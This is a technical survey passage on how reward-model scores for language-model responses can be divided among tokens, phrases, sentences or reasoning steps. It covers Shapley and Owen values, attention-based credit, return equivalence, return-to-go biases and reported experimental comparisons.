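For film reviews, the model's output is not additive, but a short list of small groups of tokens describes most of it. This is only partly true for questions. Each list applies to a single text, so another text needs a new list and thousands more masked copies.

### Which words interact

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of tokens in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing ones. They took sentences from Wikipedia, cut them to 50 tokens, and replaced one or both tokens of a pair with a padding token. Their measure is an approximation to the Shapley-Taylor index that keeps all the other tokens in place:

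‖f(all) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)‖ / ‖f(all)‖

Here f is the model's vector of probabilities for the token it is predicting, and ‖ ‖ is vector length. The result has no sign, so it doesn't show whether two tokens depend on each other or repeat the same information.

Interactions weakened as the two tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues conclude from the second result that the models treat distant text as a bag of words, whose effects add up. But the measure doesn't adjust for how much the two tokens affect the prediction, so a distant pair with little effect will have a small interaction whether or not its effects add up.

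Among pairs the same distance apart, tokens with a closer grammatical connection also interacted more strongly, and this pattern was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2. Tokens in the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", interacted more than the average pair. In BERT this held at all distances, while in GPT-2 it held only when the tokens were further from each other and from the predicted token. But pieces of a single word interacted less in BERT, perhaps because one piece makes the others easy to guess.

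These results give some support to formulas that add up scores for short stretches of text, but important interactions can also span long distances. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, people had marked three sentences as necessary for the answer, and SPEX picked out those three as the strongest three-way interaction.

The film reviews that Tsai and colleagues studied with Faith-Shap show both kinds of interaction. One review ends "I was completely blown away." In another, the reviewer complains of wanting an easy film about the history of Texas and getting "a headache instead". The Faith-Shap scores are contributions to the predicted probability that the review is positive.

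| Words | First word | Second word | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| blown, away | +0.15 | under 0.05 in size | +0.29 |
| only, good | under 0.07 in size | +0.18 | −0.24 |
| headache, instead | −0.21 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| appalling, waste | −0.25 | −0.35 | +0.26 |

"Blown" has some positive value alone, but most of the praise appears only with "away". In the last two rows, each word is a complaint, and the positive interaction means the second complaint adds less than it would alone. Part of this may come from the scale, because a probability can't fall below zero and so two very negative words can't both subtract their full amounts. The raw scores that Kang and colleagues used for reviews have no such floor, and neither do the scores of a typical reward model.

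Interactions can also help explain a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, Kang and colleagues found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", formed a four-way interaction that pushed the model towards that answer. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

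### What is known about reward models

These experiments hide parts of the input to a classifier, a question-answering model or a next-token predictor. None of them masks a response and scores what remains with a reward model. For question answering, the output measures whether the model would still give its original answer, which may be a bad one. The random masks hide about half the words, far more than a competent policy would leave out, so an additive formula may fit the policy's responses better than it fits these masked inputs.

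There is no known direct measurement of interactions between tokens inside a reward model. The data would be easy to collect, because Cao and colleagues and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) already use reward models to score subsets of a response in order to calculate Shapley values. The same scores could be used to estimate interactions between pairs and triples of tokens. However, Nikulkov found that an ordinary reward model's scores become meaningful only near the token that ends the response. If some subsets left out that token, it might appear to interact with all the others.

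Small changes to whole responses provide some indirect evidence. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to prompts and responses, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation. Most of the changes preserve the meaning, and none should change which response is better. They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy dropped substantially across models and kinds of change. They also trained three reward models. The table compares two of them, a standard model and one trained to give paraphrases similar scores. The third used data augmentation (extra, altered copies of the training examples), and its drop in accuracy was between those of the other two on every test.

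| Test | Standard: before / after changes | Similar scores for paraphrases: before / after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

A reward model can be this sensitive without any interactions. In the mathematics test, the right answers were always in a box and the wrong ones always followed a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which a fixed bonus for the box could explain. A better test of additivity is to add the same text to both responses and see whether their ranking changes, as it does with negation. One of the changes comes close to this test. It puts ten quotation marks on each side of both responses, but it also puts them around the prompt, which could itself affect the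 ranking.

Response length is the simplest additive score, since it gives every word the same value. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between two explanations about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Length alone predicted their choices hardly better than guessing unless the difference in length was large. The longer explanation won 49.7% of the time when the difference was at most 10 words, 52.7% for 11 to 25 words, 51.2% for 26 to 50, and 58.7% for larger differences. Giving different words different values might predict these choices better, and length may matter more for other kinds of response.

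## Training on Shapley values and attention weights

Several training methods divide a response's score among its tokens after the policy has finished writing it, so a token's reward can reflect the words after it as well as those before it. If the token rewards add up to the response's score, the best policy stays the same, but that guarantee doesn't cover the way training usually turns rewards into credit.

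### Four ways to divide the score

A reward model is usually a transformer, a network that computes its internal state at each token partly from a weighted average over the text so far. These attention weights are positive and add up to 1. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses them to divide the score among the response's tokens. Its method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the final token, where the model computes its score. It rescales the weights on the response's tokens to add up to 1, then multiplies each by the score to get that token's reward. The reward model already computes these weights, so dividing the score takes almost no extra computation.

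Attention weights show where the network takes information from, but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, all the rewards in a response have the same sign, so a bad phrase in a good response gets a positive reward. The weights can also fall on unhelpful tokens. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a film review ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story", and ABC gives much of the credit to the final period.

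SCAR, a method proposed by Cao and colleagues, uses Shapley values to split the score among the parts of a response, with missing parts blanked out. In the same review, "moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2 out of a total of about 10, and several words in the earlier phrase "disturbing to sit through" get negative rewards. To save computation, SCAR uses Owen values, which approximate Shapley values by adding or removing neighboring words in blocks. The number of reward model calls then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of exponentially.

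*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's authors, presents SCAR as a remedy for the unreliable scores that reward models give to unfinished text. But reward models can also give unreliable scores to SCAR's blanked-out copies.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* mixes token scores from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which also fits an additive formula to masked copies of a text but weights the copies differently. The mixture can also include attention weights. A search procedure picks a mixture, trains the policy briefly with it, measures the average reward on held-out prompts, and uses the result to choose the next mixture. The search runs for 25 rounds of 80 samples each.

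Before mixing, this method converts the token scores into positive shares of the response score, with each share proportional to exp(token score). This step discards the signs, and when the response score is negative, it can give most of the penalty to a word with a positive Shapley value. In "not good", the Shapley values are −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", which become shares of 12% and 88%. The response score is −1, so "not" gets a reward of −0.12 and "good" gets −0.88. The average scores in the paper's experiments were well above zero, so this may have affected few responses there.

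Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much the score would change if a meaningless token took a given token's place. Testing every token directly would take one run of the reward model per token. They use a first-order approximation that needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network:

token reward ≈ ⟨e(token) − e(null), ∇score⟩

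Here e is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input, and ∇score is the slope of the score with respect to those numbers.

A first-order approximation ignores interactions between words. Let a be 1 when "not" is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b do the same for "good". The formula 2b − 3ab then reproduces the toy scores. Its slopes at the complete review are −3 for "not" and −1 for "good", the same as their leave-one-out scores. Based on these slopes, removing both words would raise the score by 4, but it would rise by only 1, from −1 to 0, and the 3-point difference is due to the interaction. The slopes also add up to −4 instead of the review's score of −1, so one would have to rescale them to divide the score between the words.

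### Why the best policy stays the same

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call two decision processes strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and have the same expected total for every episode. Token rewards meet this condition if they add up to the response score for every response. The expected total under any policy π is then

Σ_y π(y | x) × [r₁(y) + … + r_T(y)] = Σ_y π(y | x) × score(y),

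where the outer sum runs over all possible responses. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the best policy is the same too. The argument places no restriction on what each token reward depends on. It covers Shapley values, attention shares and an even split over all tokens, and it would also cover random numbers with the right total.

The theorem therefore can't show that a division is useful. Arjona-Medina and colleagues want one that makes the expected future reward zero after every step, so that a learner can judge each step by its immediate reward. They compare this to a watch repairer who adds the average delivery cost to the repair cost, and can then decide whether a repair is profitable without considering delivery separately. They prove that the expected reward for a step must then be the change in the expected total, which for text is the prefix-value split. RUDDER approximates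 this split by training a network to predict an episode's total reward from its steps and using the change in the prediction as each step's reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two attribution methods that use later steps to calculate an earlier step's contribution. They preferred differences between predictions because rewards based on later information tend to have high variance.

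In Appendix A, Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR keeps the total reward for every response the same. This property, return equivalence, is enough for their theorem about the best policy, but it doesn't make SCAR a case of potential-based shaping, which adds changes in a potential to the reward. The proof starts from that construction, and they state that they need to show their change to the rewards has this form, but they don't show it.

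The potential in ABC's proof is the finished response's score times the sum of the attention weights so far. But a potential must depend on the prefix alone. After "not", the review may end with a score of +1 or −1, so this potential would need two values for the same prefix. The proof's conclusion still holds, because the rewards add up to a fixed multiple of the score. Chan and colleagues believe that their guarantee no longer holds when they use attention shares alone, with no extra reward at the end, but return equivalence covers that case too.

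Outside language, *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict an episode's total reward and uses the attention weights to determine each step's contribution. Methods based on potentials can offer stronger guarantees, according to the paper.

### When the return-to-go reverses a preference

The difference between these guarantees matters because training commonly uses the return-to-go as a token's credit, which leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. Leaving them out is harmless if the token could not have affected them. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule from the explicit assumption that a reward depends on the past and not on the future. Shapley values for a finished response violate that assumption because a token's value can depend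 on the tokens that come after it.

A calculation with the toy reviews shows the consequence.

| Review | Reward of "not" | Reward of second word | Return-to-go of second word | Sum of all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not terrible | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| not good | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

After "not", the return-to-go is 1 point higher for "good" than for "terrible", although the full score is 2 points higher for "terrible". The return-to-go leaves out the reward of "not", which came earlier, and that reward is 3 points higher when the next word is "terrible". The rewards add up to the full score for both reviews, but training on the return-to-go pushes the model toward "good", the word with the lower full score.

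Neither a baseline nor more samples would help, because the error is in the average update.

For two-word responses, the Shapley formula shows when the reversal happens. If the second word could be b or c after the same first word a, their returns-to-go differ by

½ [v(b) − v(c)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(a, c)].

The first bracket compares the two words on their own, and the second compares them in context. Only the second matters for choosing the next word. With "terrible" as b and "good" as c, the brackets are −4 and +2, so the result is −1. The preference reverses whenever the first bracket has the opposite sign to the second and is larger in magnitude.

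The reversal can change the policy that training produces. In the original toy reviews it does little damage, because "good" alone has the highest score and the policy can learn to avoid "not". But if "good" alone scored only +0.5, the best review would be "not terrible", at +1. After "not", the Shapley value would be −0.25 for "good" and −0.5 for "terrible", so the policy would still learn to follow "not" with "good". Because "not good" scores −1, the policy would learn to avoid "not" and settle on "good" alone, which scores half a point less than "not terrible".

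SCAR can distribute a fraction α of the score according to Shapley values and leave the rest on the last token. In the original example, the second word's return-to-go is then 1 − 1.5α for "terrible" and −1 + 1.5α for "good", so "terrible" has the higher return-to-go only if α is below 2/3. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 for two of their tasks and 1.0 for the third.

Giving every token the sum of all the rewards removes the error, but that sum is the response score, so the division no longer has any effect. Another option is to change how the method fills in missing words. Cao and colleagues use blanks, though they write that one would ideally sample the words from the policy. In the resampling example from the discussion of Shapley values, "not" gets 0 in both reviews, "terrible" gets +1 and "good" gets −1, so the return-to-go has the right order. This works because the choice of second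 word no longer changes the reward of "not", but it isn't guaranteed to work for longer responses.

An even split causes a different problem. Token t of a response with T tokens has a return-to-go of

score × (T − t + 1) / T.

If all responses have the same length, this reduces the credit of later tokens but doesn't change its sign. If lengths vary, the credit depends on how much text follows. Suppose a policy can stop at the tenth token or continue to the twentieth, and both responses score 1. Stopping gets a credit of 0.10 and continuing gets 0.55, so training favors the longer response. If both scored −1, training would favor the shorter one. ABC can also misplace credit because the choice of a token can change how much attention falls on the tokens before it.

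### Discounting and advantage estimates

Return equivalence also assumes that a reward counts the same wherever it falls. With a discount factor below 1, moving a reward earlier makes it worth more. Suppose response A scores 1.0, all of it on the tenth token, and response B scores 0.9, all of it on the first. With a discount factor of 0.95, A's return from the start of the response is 0.95⁹ = 0.63 and B's is 0.90, so the worse response has the higher return. The experiments with ABC and SCAR avoid this problem because they set the discount factor to 1.

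PPO usually has a second factor, λ, in its advantage estimates. Let V be the value network's estimate of the remaining reward, which is zero once the response has ended. Without discounting, the surprise at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + V(prefix with token t) − V(prefix before token t),

and the token's estimated advantage is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … If λ is 1, this is the return-to-go minus a baseline. If λ is smaller, distant rewards count for less, and the value network has to make up the difference. With a perfect value network, the average update would be the same for every λ, including any error from the return-to-go.

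Early in training, the value network is inaccurate. Suppose it outputs 0 everywhere, λ is 0.95 (a common setting), and a response has 150 tokens and a score of 1. With the whole reward at the end, the first token's credit is 0.95¹⁴⁹, or about 0.0005. With an even split, it is about 0.13. The even split adds no information, but it gets the score to the early tokens before the value network has learned to do so. The difference is sharper with estimates that stop after a fixed number of tokens, because a reward beyond the cutoff has no direct effect.

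Dense rewards can therefore help by compensating for a weak value network. But with such a network, where the rewards fall also changes the average update, so it is not enough for them to sum to the correct total.

### What the experiments found

Cao and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three tasks and averaged the results over five random seeds:

- GPT-2 small continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave higher scores to more positive ones.
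- Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts, with a reward model of the same size that agreed with about 74% of human preferences in a validation set.
- OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests from a dataset about helpfulness, with a reward model of three billion parameters.

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with ABC, an even split and the usual single reward at the end. Chan and colleagues had earlier compared the other three methods on similar tasks. The table shows average rewards on test prompts after training for Cao and colleagues, and average rewards during training for Chan and colleagues, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

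| Experiment | End only | Even split | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Film reviews, Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 | |
| Summaries, Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Summaries, Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 | |
| Helpfulness, Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |
| Helpfulness, Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | |

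SCAR had the highest reward on all three tasks. AI judges also preferred its responses, though by modest margins. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from end-only training 61.2% of the time and to ABC's 60.3% of the time. On helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR to end-only training in 56.3% of comparisons and to ABC in 54.9%. The judges compared about 1,000 responses per task, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain these margins. Chan and colleagues had found a larger advantage for ABC over end-only training on helpfulness, where ABC won 69.3% of the time.

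For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with Shapley values for single tokens, compared with 7 for phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, but the comparison used only one run of each.

### Density or correct attribution?

An even split doesn't identify which tokens mattered, yet it beat the end-only reward on film reviews in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, 7.73 to 6.86. Some of SCAR's advantage over end-only training might therefore come from spreading the reward out rather than from assigning it to the right tokens. But Chan and colleagues had earlier found that an even split did worse than the end-only reward on film reviews and better on helpfulness, the reverse of what Cao and colleagues found on both tasks. Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for these tasks, so the reversal is hard to attribute to different software. The 0.87 gap that Cao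 and colleagues found on film reviews is also about as large as the reported uncertainty of their end-only result, ±0.86.

The best evidence that density itself helps comes from longer responses. Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to lengths ranging from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As length grew, training with the end-only reward became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found. All the dense rewards stayed stable, including the even split. This fits the calculation with λ above, in which the end-only reward barely reaches the start of a long response. If that is the cause, setting λ to 1 might work as well as a dense reward. Chan and colleagues say that other settings, which they did not search for extensively, might have prevented some of the failures.

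The even split is also an established method outside language. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists it alongside RUDDER and a compromise that fits the rewards of a random subset of steps to the total. In a small environment, an even split can identify good steps after many episodes, because a step that recurs in good episodes receives a high average reward. An exact prefix rarely recurs in text, so a language model has to generalize between similar prefixes.

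Density can't fully explain SCAR's results, because SCAR beat the even split by 1.54, 2.67 and 1.14 points on the three tasks even though both spread the reward over the response. Chan and colleagues also tested a version of ABC that took its attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. On film reviews, this did slightly better than the even split but only about as well as the end-only reward, while the reward model's attention did much better. So the choice of tokens seems to matter. Neither paper reports a more direct test, which would be to train on SCAR's own rewards after shuffling them among the tokens of each response. Shuffling would keep the total and the range of values but destroy the attribution.

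Better attribution can still produce a biased update. With the return-to-go, Shapley values partly reward words for their effect in other contexts. This could help with positive film reviews, because words like "moving" are good in most contexts and an additive formula fits such reviews fairly well. It would hurt where context often reverses a word's effect. SCAR's three tasks don't separate these cases.

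### Later comparisons

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* repeated the helpfulness task with the same types of policy and reward model, and added a test on UltraFeedback with smaller Llama models. The table shows average reward scores and win rates against the model before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons, and the win rates are corrected for length.

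| Training reward | Helpfulness: score / win rate | UltraFeedback: score / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| End only | 5.94 / 48.7% | 4.35 / 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 / 51.4% | 4.42 / 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 / 54.0% | 4.46 / 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 / 54.4% | 4.46 / 59.2% |
| Tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME | 6.58 / 56.3% | 4.51 / 64.8% |
| Tuned mixture of all three | 5.74 / 51.0% | 4.44 / 59.6% |

Here plain Shapley values scored no higher than the end-only reward on helpfulness, and attention scored higher than both. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, Shapley values ranked first of the three and attention last. The conversion to positive shares may explain some of the difference, because it removes the negative rewards that distinguish SCAR from ABC.

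The tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME had the best scores on both datasets, but adding attention weights to it lowered the helpfulness score below that of training with a reward only at the end of the response. Tuning took up to one extra pass over the training data. The comparison doesn't include a reward split evenly across tokens, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from having rewards on more tokens.

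Zhang's survey of credit assignment does not rank methods across papers because their experiments differ so much. Findings on even splits and attention conflict even on nominally the same tasks, which supports that decision.

The gradient-based method of Wu and colleagues raised performance by 4.9% on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images, and by 11.5% on the AIME24 competition problems, compared with a reward for the final outcome alone. Training also converged about four times faster. But the method starts from a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. The gains therefore combine the effect of dividing rewards among tokens with the effect of the information in those scores, which the outcome reward lacks.

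## Rewarding phrases, sentences and steps instead of tokens

The phrases "not terrible" and "not good" can each have their own value, but no fixed reward for "not" suits both. Several recent methods therefore reward phrases, sentences or steps of reasoning, and most then pass the reward on to the tokens inside.

### What grouping removes

Suppose we divide a response into units and remove only whole units. The scores of the remaining texts form a smaller coalition game, the quotient game, whose players are the units. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) uses a formula for its Möbius coefficients. The coefficient of a set of units is the sum of m(T) over every group of tokens T that lies inside those units and has at least one member in each.

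For a single unit, this sum includes every interaction between its tokens. "Not terrible" gets 0 for "not", −2 for "terrible" and +3 for the pair, a total of +1. If we attach "not" to whatever word follows it, the toy scorer becomes additive, with fixed values of +2 for "good", −2 for "terrible", −1 for "not good" and +1 for "not terrible". But treating phrases as units makes the vocabulary much larger. 50,000 tokens can form 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so a model has to generalize between phrases instead of learning each value separately.

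Grouping tokens into larger units doesn't remove the interactions between those units. Suppose a recipe ends with "Serve the soup hot" and "Serve the soup chilled". Either sentence alone is a usable instruction and scores +1, but together they score −1, so the pair has a coefficient of −3. Treating both sentences as one unit removes the interaction, but the unit's score of −1 doesn't show that deleting either sentence would fix the recipe.

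### The Owen value

Once the units have their rewards, the tokens inside still need theirs. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, is a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. It averages a part's effect on the score over only those orders in which the members of each unit stay together. For a part i in a unit with b parts, in a response with M units,

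Owenᵢ = sum over R and S of [|R|! (M − |R| − 1)! / M!] × [|S|! (b − |S| − 1)! / b!] × [v(R, S and i) − v(R and S)],

where R is any set of other units and S is any set of other parts from i's own unit. In Möbius terms, each coefficient m(T) is divided equally among the units that T touches, and each unit's share is then divided equally among T's members in that unit. As He and colleagues note, a unit's parts together get exactly the unit's Shapley value in the quotient game.

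In the three-step proof from the discussion of interaction indices, each step earns 1 point and all three together earn a bonus of 6. The ordinary Shapley values are 3, 3 and 3. If the first two steps form one unit and the last step another, each unit gets half the bonus, and the Owen values are 2.5, 2.5 and 4. If the last two steps form a unit instead, the values are 4, 2.5 and 2.5. The proof is the same in both cases, so the credit depends partly on how the steps are grouped. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* likewise finds, for images and tables of data, that the quality of Owen values depends critically on the groups.

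The Owen value also needs fewer scores, because at most one unit is partly present in any subset. For 12 words in four three-word phrases, it scores 208 subsets instead of 4,096. Nesting phrases within sentences and sentences within paragraphs reduces the number further. The SHAP software package uses such a hierarchy, and SCAR uses the same idea to reduce computation.

### Phrases in search queries

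In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite vague shopping queries. Their method, OSPO, splits the rewritten query into phrases, searches with various groups of adjacent phrases, and scores each list of results. A phrase's value is its average effect on the score when it is added to a neighboring group. A typical fashion query has five to eight phrases and needs 13 to 40 searches. The method suits search because a fragment such as "blue midi dress" is itself a valid query, whereas reward models are trained on complete responses.

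Nath and colleagues call these averages Owen values, but their formula differs from the standard one for Owen values. In the three-step proof, no unbroken run contains the first and last steps without the middle one, so the middle step gets none of the bonus. If the empty text counts as a run, the values are 3, 1 and 3, which add up to 7, not 9.

OSPO then turns the values into credit:

credit of token t = T × (token's share of the total value) × (advantage of the whole response),

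where T is the number of tokens. The average credit equals the response's advantage, whatever its length. But when a response is worse than average, its most useful phrase gets the largest penalty. Suppose a query scores 0.30 in a group that averages 0.50, and two phrases of equal length contribute 0.25 and 0.05. Without GRPO's usual rescaling, the advantage is −0.20, and the credits are −0.33 for the better phrase and −0.07 for the worse one.

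OSPO still did well in the experiments. The table shows a standard measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant products appear nearer the top.

| Dataset and model size | GRPO | PPO | OSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon queries, 7 billion parameters | 0.418 | | 0.522 |
| H&M fashion, 7 billion | 0.379 | | 0.436 |
| H&M fashion, 3 billion | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| H&M fashion, 1.5 billion | 0.307 | 0.333 | 0.361 |

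When Nath and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models with a different search system, OSPO kept its lead on Amazon queries (0.394 to 0.301) but lost almost all of it on fashion queries (0.190 to 0.184). They also tried OSPO on summaries of customers' tastes, with sentences as units and a reward model as the scorer. OSPO won 49.1% of comparisons with GRPO and lost 42.5%.

Allowing subsets with gaps caused training to collapse, with a score of 0.113 against 0.782 for the best setting in the same test, so adjacency mattered, at least for queries. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may underrepresent dependencies between distant phrases. They didn't test single tokens as units, so the gains show that OSPO beats uniform credit but don't show whether phrases work better than tokens.

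### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue for rewarding sentences. When people judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, they are judging sentences more than tokens. A reward model's score is also noisy, and Chen and colleagues argue that dividing it too finely amplifies the noise.

Their method replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) change. From these changes it estimates an influence vector vᵢ for each sentence i, which points in the direction of meaning that raises the score. It then looks for positive weights β such that

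uᵢ × βᵢ = 1, where uᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β_K v_K⟩,

and gives each sentence a share of the score proportional to uᵢ. The condition comes from Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain by maximizing the product of what the parties receive. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the shares are proportional to their lengths, so in a two-sentence response, a sentence with twice the influence of the other gets two thirds of the score. Finally, a small network, which learns alongside the policy, divides each sentence's reward among its tokens.

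Like attention weights, the shares are always positive, so a harmful sentence can receive a reward. The method also changes only one sentence at a time, so if two sentences state the same wrong dose, neither appears to have any influence.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the full method with versions that had only the sentence stage or only the token stage, and with ABC and SCAR. They used GPT-4o mini and a separate reward model to evaluate the responses.

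| Full method against | GPT-4o mini: won / lost | Reward model: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| Sentence stage only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token stage only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |
| ABC | 51.5% / 38.0% | 48.7% / 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1% / 43.1% | 45.8% / 44.1% |

Which stage matters more depends on the judge. The full method has a larger lead over the sentence-only version in GPT-4o mini's judgments, and a larger lead over the token-only version in the reward model's scores. The token-only version ended training with a higher average reward than the sentence-only one, but it was less stable early in training when Chen and colleagues used more aggressive settings. These training results support their claim about stability better than any claim that rewarding sentences leads to better responses.

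Another approach is to train a reward model that scores segments directly. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one on ordinary comparisons of whole responses, because people rarely label segments. The segments are short, semantically complete stretches of text whose boundaries vary with the content. The resulting policies were competitive on three common tests of chat models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, says the segment scores are usually added to give the total, whereas *Stop Summation* (2025) takes the minimum over steps. In the textbook's version, the reward model uses the whole response as input when it scores each segment. A segment can therefore get a low score for contradicting an earlier one, and adding the scores doesn't require each segment to have a fixed value regardless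 of the rest of the response.

### Steps of reasoning

For mathematical solutions, the natural unit is a step. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the steps of a solution into alternative chains and credits each step with its average contribution. On seven benchmarks, it improved accuracy by up to 11.6% and cut the number of tokens by up to 18.1%, in part because it can drop steps that receive zero credit. Dropping them could be risky in principle, because a part with a Shapley value of zero can still matter, like the quotation marks in an earlier example.

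Reordering steps makes sense only if they can come in another order. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) prove in *SPRM* that if only one order is admissible, averaging over admissible orders gives each step the change in score when it is added, which is the telescoping split. Suppose a solution does two independent calculations and then combines them, and scores 1 only if all three steps are present. The calculations can come in either order, but the combination must come last, so it gets all the credit, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would give each step a third.

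Bao and colleagues train a network that takes the embeddings of all the steps and predicts whether the final answer is right. To avoid choosing an order, they gradually move all the embeddings together from blank to their real values and add up each step's effect on the prediction along the way. In the toy formula from the previous section, 2b − 3ab, this gives −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", the same as their Shapley values. Most points on the path don't correspond to any text, so the network's predictions there may mean little. The reward model trained on these credits scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, the test of locating the first wrong step, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

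### The same step in different tokens

*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) gives a more basic reason to prefer steps, which is that token boundaries are partly an accident of how the software cuts up text. "Indivisible" might be split into "in", "div" and "isible", or into "indiv" and "isible". Suppose writing the word raises the chance of a right answer from 0.40 to 0.60, and the chance is 0.45 after "in" and 0.55 after "indiv". The token credits are then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 with the first split, and 0.15 and 0.05 with the second. Both sets add up to 0.20.

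The same argument applies to wording. "But" can be a different token if it has a capital letter, a leading space or a comma attached, although its role in the reasoning is unchanged. Two versions of a step may have different numbers of tokens and different credits for each token, but the same total credit.

Two wordings of a step get the same total credit only if the policy is equally likely to succeed after either one. A real model may continue differently after a paraphrase because the words in the prefix are different. A step's credit should therefore depend less on wording than token credits do, but it may still depend on it somewhat.

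He and Li also show that small credits are expensive to measure. They estimate a prefix value by having the policy complete the response N times. To get the sign of a difference Δ right with an error probability of at most α, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/Δ²) × ln(2/α).

Testing a step worth 0.20 with an error probability of 5% takes about 185 completions from each prefix. If the credit is spread evenly over 20 tokens, each token is worth 0.01 and needs about 74,000. There are also 20 times as many units to test, so the total number of completions is 8,000 times higher. He and Li note that this doesn't hold when the credit is concentrated on a few decisive tokens, as it may be when a step contains one wrong number.

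Even steps can be too small to measure well. He and Li used 128 completions per prefix to evaluate 30,000 steps. The average credit was +0.032 in successful responses and −0.021 in failed ones, but the standard error for a single step can be as high as 0.06. They found negative credit for 32.6% of the steps in successful responses and positive credit for 30.2% of those in failed ones. Some of these steps were probably real mistakes or progress, but noise could explain many of the signs.

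### How large a unit should be

A larger unit makes an error harder to locate. If a 50-token step gets a penalty for one wrong number, the other 49 tokens get it too. In the extreme case, the unit is the whole response, and the training signal is as sparse as it was before the reward was split.

Some methods therefore assign credit to smaller units. *SAEPO* (2026) contrasts right and wrong attempts at the same question using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, and adjusts the credit of single tokens accordingly. It improved average accuracy and training efficiency with several base models. Zhang describes FinePO, a method for reading charts and diagrams that scores the individual operations within a reasoning step.

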